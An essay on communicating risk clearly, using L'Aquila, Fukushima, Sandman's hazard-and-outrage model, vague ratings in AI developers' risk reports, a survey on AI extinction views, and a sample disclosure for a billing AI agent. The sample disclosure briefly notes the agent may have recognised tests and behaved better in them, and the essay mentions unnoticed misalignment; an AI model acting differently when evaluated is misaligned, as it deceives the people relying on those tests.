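A badly chosen period can mislead people even when the number is right. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. A town that had one last spring still has a 1% chance of another next year, though the name can make people think it is safe for a century. The chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. Someone with a 30-year mortgage can use that figure more easily than either "1%" or "100-year".

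Likewise, if the billing agent leaks a record in 1 of every 100,000 replies, a customer who receives 20 replies a year needs to know that their chance of a leak is about 1 in 5,000 each year. A regulator needs to know that the company, which sends a million replies a day, should expect ten leaks a day.

### L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A local technician was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists consider unreliable. Officials wanted to calm people, and an expert commission met in the city on March 31. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy, and he agreed when the reporter suggested a glass of wine. On April 6, an earthquake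 killed 309 people.

De Bernardinis's explanation was wrong. Small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake, and a cluster of them makes a large one more likely in the next few days, though still improbable. In 2012 a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution's case was about poor risk assessment and false reassurance, although many people abroad thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Relatives testified that some families who used to go outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside that night because of what officials had said.

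An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his penalty to a suspended sentence of two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015. Nobody can know how many people would have gone outside without the interview. But officials could have told residents that a large earthquake was more likely than usual though still improbable, that nobody could rule it out, and that old stone houses were the most dangerous places to sleep. People who usually went outdoors after a tremor would then have had no reason to stop.

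### Japan's belief in absolute safety

For decades, Japanese power companies and officials assured towns near nuclear plants that a severe accident would not happen. Many Japanese now call this assurance the "safety myth". It discouraged preparation, because adding a safeguard or holding a realistic evacuation drill would have implied that the plants had not been safe enough before.

Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, admitted in 2012 that it had feared adding protection against severe accidents would alarm local people and help people suing to close plants. In 2008 Tepco had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could reach the site, far higher than its defenses allowed for, but it had not strengthened them by 2011.

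Residents were unprepared too. A parliamentary inquiry found that only about 20% of people in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government ordered the first 3-kilometer evacuation that evening. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that a major factor in the accident was the widespread assumption that one like it was unthinkable. Tepco also saved money by waiting, so the belief in absolute safety may have been partly an excuse.

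### Hazard and outrage

In the 1980s, the American risk communication consultant Peter Sandman proposed that "risk = hazard + outrage". He used "hazard" to mean how much harm to expect, which is narrower than its usual meaning in safety engineering. "Outrage" is how upset people are, for reasons such as dread, distrust or having had no choice. Nobody can literally add the two quantities, but the formula helps communicators work out what kind of message people need.

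When the harm is serious and people don't care, as when residents forget that their levee can fail, the communicator has to make them more concerned. When the harm is small and people are furious, more statistics rarely help. Sandman advises organizations to listen, admit past mistakes and share control, for example by letting neighbors check a factory's emissions themselves. When people are upset about a serious danger, he advises giving them something useful to do.

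In experiments that Sandman and colleagues published in 1993, people who read invented news stories about a chemical spill considered it riskier when the story described an evasive agency and angry residents. That supports the idea that an organization's conduct affects how dangerous people think something is. It also means that a company could calm people about a serious danger by being polite. And some outrage is a reasonable objection to an unfair arrangement, which remains unfair even if the company listens sympathetically.

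### What makers have to disclose

European law requires makers of medical devices to reduce risk first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and to tell users about any risk that remains. For implants and other devices in the highest risk class, the maker must also write a public summary that includes the remaining risks and side effects. The summary must be clear to the intended user and, where relevant, to the patient.

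AI developers publish system cards with new models to describe tests of their abilities and behavior. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that its risk reports have a broader scope, covering all of its models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its safeguards. It expects to publish one every three to six months. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for these reports, has sections on their contents, redactions and outside review.

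The reports have been useful. Mowshowitz was skeptical at first but now welcomes them, because Anthropic has revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. Still, a company can disclose only the problems it has found. The February report listed real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, and rated the risk from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible". As The Next Web reported in August, those classifiers were not running on the contractors' platforms until April. Readers could have judged the rating better if the report had listed which safeguards the company had recently checked, and where.

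### What does "low" mean?

The summary of the February report rates four kinds of catastrophic risk, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new chemical and biological weapons. Readers can rank the risks, but they can't tell how large any of them is or what period the ratings cover. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another takes it to mean 1 in 20 a year, the first expects about a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years and the second expects about 40%.

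The type of harm is also unclear. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and chose not to adopt a legal definition. California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic's ratings cover it.

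The August report has the same problem in its individual claims. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". On the IPCC's scale, that phrase could mean a 9% chance, which would be alarming. Anthropic presumably meant a much lower chance, but readers have to guess.

A change of rating is hard to interpret too. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because it was less certain, Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), emphasized the increase. Readers can't tell from a one-word rating how much of the change reflects greater danger rather than uncertainty.

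There is a good case for withholding numbers that the evidence can't support. Readers may take a guess for a measurement, and a company might choose a convenient number that nobody could disprove. Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that vague words have an advantage, because experts who disagree about the number can often agree on the word.

These are reasons to avoid false precision, but the company can still state the period and the type of harm without estimating anything. It can also give a broad range and explain where it came from. For example, it could say that 12 of its staff put the chance of a catastrophe from its current models in the next year between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and that these are judgments, not measurements. People who can choose between "very low" and "low" must have some idea of where one ends and the other begins. If they don't, it would be more honest to say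 that they can't estimate the risk than to call it "low".

### Before and after a talk on AI risk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the danger that AI will cause human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that asked people, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

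Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 54 of the 89 gave the same answer as before, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, 9 gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none gave a higher answer and 2 gave a lower one. People also became more confident, especially the newcomers.

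This was a small group who had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About half of the audience didn't complete both surveys, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the rest may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, though that question didn't assume unimpeded development.

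The study is decent evidence that an hour of talk can change newcomers' minds and make them surer of their views. It doesn't show whether their new views were more accurate, or how long they lasted. A follow-up could ask people to explain the best argument on each side, to measure what they had learned.

### A statement for the billing agent

A company whose billing agent has completed 10,000 tests without a leak might tell its customers this:

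> Our billing agent could send your record to someone who has no right to see it. We tested it on 10,000 real billing questions and found no leaks. We are 95% confident that it leaks a record in at most 3 of every 10,000 replies; an agent with a higher leak rate would have had at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing all our tests. At that upper limit, if you receive 20 replies a year, your chance of a leak would be about 6 in 1,000 a year, and there would be about 300 leaks a day across all our customers. During the tests, the agent attached the wrong record 40 times. A separate filter stopped all 40, so your privacy depends on that filter. These figures apply to the current version of the agent, answering billing questions in English with its present tools. We have not tested it against people who try to trick it, and it may have recognized some of our tests and behaved better in them. We will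 publish a new figure if we find a leak, and withdraw these figures if we change the agent, its tools or the filter. If we find that we have leaked your record, we will tell you within three days. You can ask for a person to handle your email instead.

The bound comes from the rule of three, and the rest of the statement gives readers the information to use it. Some customers will be alarmed by 300 leaks a day and ask for a person. That is reasonable on this evidence, and the company can respond by collecting more. If it starts with 1,000 replies a day and has staff check every one, 300 days without a leak would support a bound of 1 in 100,000.

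Before publishing the statement, the company should show it to a few dozen customers. It could ask them how many leaks a day the tests leave possible, whether the figures cover attackers, and what they would do if they didn't want the agent to answer them. If many of them say that the tests ruled out leaks, the company needs to rewrite the statement.
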